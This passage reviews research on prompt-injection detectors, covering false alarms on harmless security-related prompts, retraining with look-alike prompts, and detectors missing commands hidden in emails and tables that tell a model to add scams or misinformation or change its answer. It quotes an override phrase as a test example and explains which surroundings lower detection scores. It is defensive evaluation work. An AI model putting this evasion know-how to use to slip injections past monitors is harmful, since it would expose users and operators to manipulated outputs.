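An obvious remedy is to add harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data. In *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026), Shire and Kim tested how far the benefits extend. They trained two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, as detectors on about 27,000 prompts. On ordinary test prompts, the detectors reached F1 scores of 98.8% and 98.3%.

Shire and Kim then tested both on harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts and instructions. They wrote 600 of these to resemble attacks. They selected another 872 by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, whether or not a detector had flagged them. Finally, they added 419 harmless look-alikes of their own to the training data and retrained the detectors. None of the look-alikes appeared in the test sets. The table gives false-positive rates, averaged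 over five training runs.

| Harmless test prompts | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with look-alikes | DistilBERT | DistilBERT with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From outside sources | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The look-alikes almost eliminated false alarms on prompts written in a similar way. On prompts from outside sources, they made no measurable difference for DeBERTa, and DistilBERT's improvement varied too much between training runs to be reliable. A developer who tested only on similarly written prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Varying the position of inserted distractors had a similar limit for reading-comprehension models, because it removed only the regularities the researchers varied.

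Using more look-alikes didn't help either. When Shire and Kim varied the number of look-alikes from 100 to 419, false alarms on outside prompts did not steadily decline. They didn't test look-alikes drawn from the outside sources, so the results are evidence against narrow look-alikes, not the remedy in general.

No alarm threshold kept F1 at 95% or more while flagging at most 10% of the outside prompts. At that F1, DeBERTa flagged an average of at least 22.6% of them. In the training run that Shire and Kim examined, almost a third of the harmless test prompts had an attack probability of 0.9 or more, so these weren't borderline cases.

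### What the remaining false alarms have in common

Wording is part of the explanation. A simple program that searched for suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of ordinary test attacks but flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts about security and similar subjects. Shire and Kim also trained a linear model on counts of words and word pairs, whose weights are easy to inspect. "Disregard", "directives" and "hidden" strongly raised the model's attack score. It gave an attack probability of 0.717 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky.

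DeBERTa was also sensitive to sentence form, flagging 59.1% of the outside prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are" and 24.7% of the others. It flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, but only 18.3% and 4.7% of those from the other two collections. The training data included rewritten harmless prompts from those two collections but none from LMSYS. One would expect this pattern if the detector had learned to treat familiar sources as harmless, and some effect of the source remained after Shire and Kim accounted for sentence form. They didn't test this more directly by retraining the detectors without one of the familiar sources.

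Shire and Kim ran something close to an artifact test by changing the format of harmless prompts while trying to keep the content the same. DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of prompts placed inside JSON, a format programs use to exchange data, and 91.8% of prompts placed after an opening that resembled a system message. It had flagged 38.3% of the full set these prompts came from. Nobody independently checked that the changed prompts were still clearly harmless, and the official-looking opening could make some of them ambiguous.

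ProtectAIv2, which was trained on other data, had a different weakness. At its standard threshold, it flagged 41.0% of the prompts the researchers wrote and only 8.3% of those from outside sources, though it also missed 14.2% of ordinary test attacks. So prompts from outside sources are not harder for every detector.

### Confident misses under new attack types

Biswas tested whether detectors give uncertain scores to the attacks they miss, which would let an application pass those cases to a person or a slower check. Biswas chose each threshold using direct injections, which are prompts that contain only an attack, then used the same threshold on other kinds of attack. Some of these were instructions, placed at the end of an email or table, to add scams or misinformation to the model's answer or to change its form, for example by replying in emoji or another language.

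| Share of attacks missed | ProtectAIv2 | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Scams and misinformation in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Commands in a document to change the answer's form | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, even though the type of attack had not changed. They did much better on jailbreaks, which Biswas thinks are close to their training data, so changing the type of attack doesn't always make detection worse.

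Biswas measured confidence by S, the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the attack probability. S was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to calculate it. These values are less striking than they seem, because a low threshold guarantees a high S. A detector misses an attack only if p is below the threshold t, so S must be greater than 1 − t. With a threshold of 0.004, S must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks had average probabilities of about 0.001 to 0.007, mostly well below the thresholds. An application that escalated only prompts with scores near 0.5 would have let all of them through.

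A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often attacks occur. For example, about 20% of the inputs it gives a 20% probability of being attacks should be attacks. On documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062 by the usual measure, but 0.907 when Biswas calculated the error on the attacks alone.

The second figure doesn't show bad calibration in the usual sense. This test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so 7.2% of the inputs were attacks. A detector that gave every input a 7.2% probability of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928, and it couldn't tell attacks from harmless documents. Biswas's comparison is therefore better evidence that good calibration doesn't imply good detection.

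Biswas tested why the detectors missed hidden commands by placing the same harmlessly worded commands in different surroundings. ProtectAIv2 gave them an average attack probability of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since the average was 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding around the command and 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. ProtectAIv2 seems to have treated ordinary prose as evidence of harmlessness, although that is where injections are normally hidden. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a different problem, because it scored these commands near zero in any surroundings.

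Changing ProtectAIv2's threshold would not have made it effective at detecting commands in documents. Its AUC on them was 0.42, slightly worse than chance, and at a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless documents, it missed 99.3% of the attacks. Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a detector by asking it whether each input contained an injection. It missed 80.5% of the same attacks at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.91, so it ranked attacks above harmless documents fairly well and mainly needed a different threshold. All the documents came from one benchmark, so these figures may not hold for other hidden injections.

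Without any other defence, 41% of the injections in documents succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, and those the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

### How accuracy can hide the failure

In this invented example, a detector fails after deployment with no visible change in accuracy. It flags every prompt that contains a certain word. Half the training prompts are attacks, and the word occurs in 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. After deployment, only 1% of prompts are attacks, and the word occurs in 30% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless prompts. The middle column shows what would happen if attacks became rarer but the use of the word stayed the same.

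| Per 100,000 prompts | Training data | Attacks rarer, same use of the word | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 45,000 | 900 | 300 |
| Attacks missed | 5,000 | 100 | 700 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 | 4,950 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 47.6% | 5.7% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.625 |

Accuracy hardly changes between training and use because 99% of the prompts in use are harmless and the detector still passes most of them. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate on these prompts. But precision falls from 98.9% to 5.7%, and recall from 90% to 30%.

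The rarity of attacks alone lowers precision to 47.6%. The change in how the word is used causes the rest of the drop in precision and all of the drop in recall and AUC. A developer who measured only precision couldn't separate the two causes.

Shire and Kim used their DeBERTa detector's error rates on ordinary test prompts to calculate how its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would fall as attacks became rarer. Precision would be 89.3% if one prompt in ten were an attack, 43.1% if it were one in a hundred, and 7.0% if it were one in a thousand. These figures assume that harmless prompts in use resemble those in the test set. The detector flagged 31.4% of the outside prompts about security. If harmless prompts in use resembled those, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct with one attack in a hundred prompts, even if it caught every attack.
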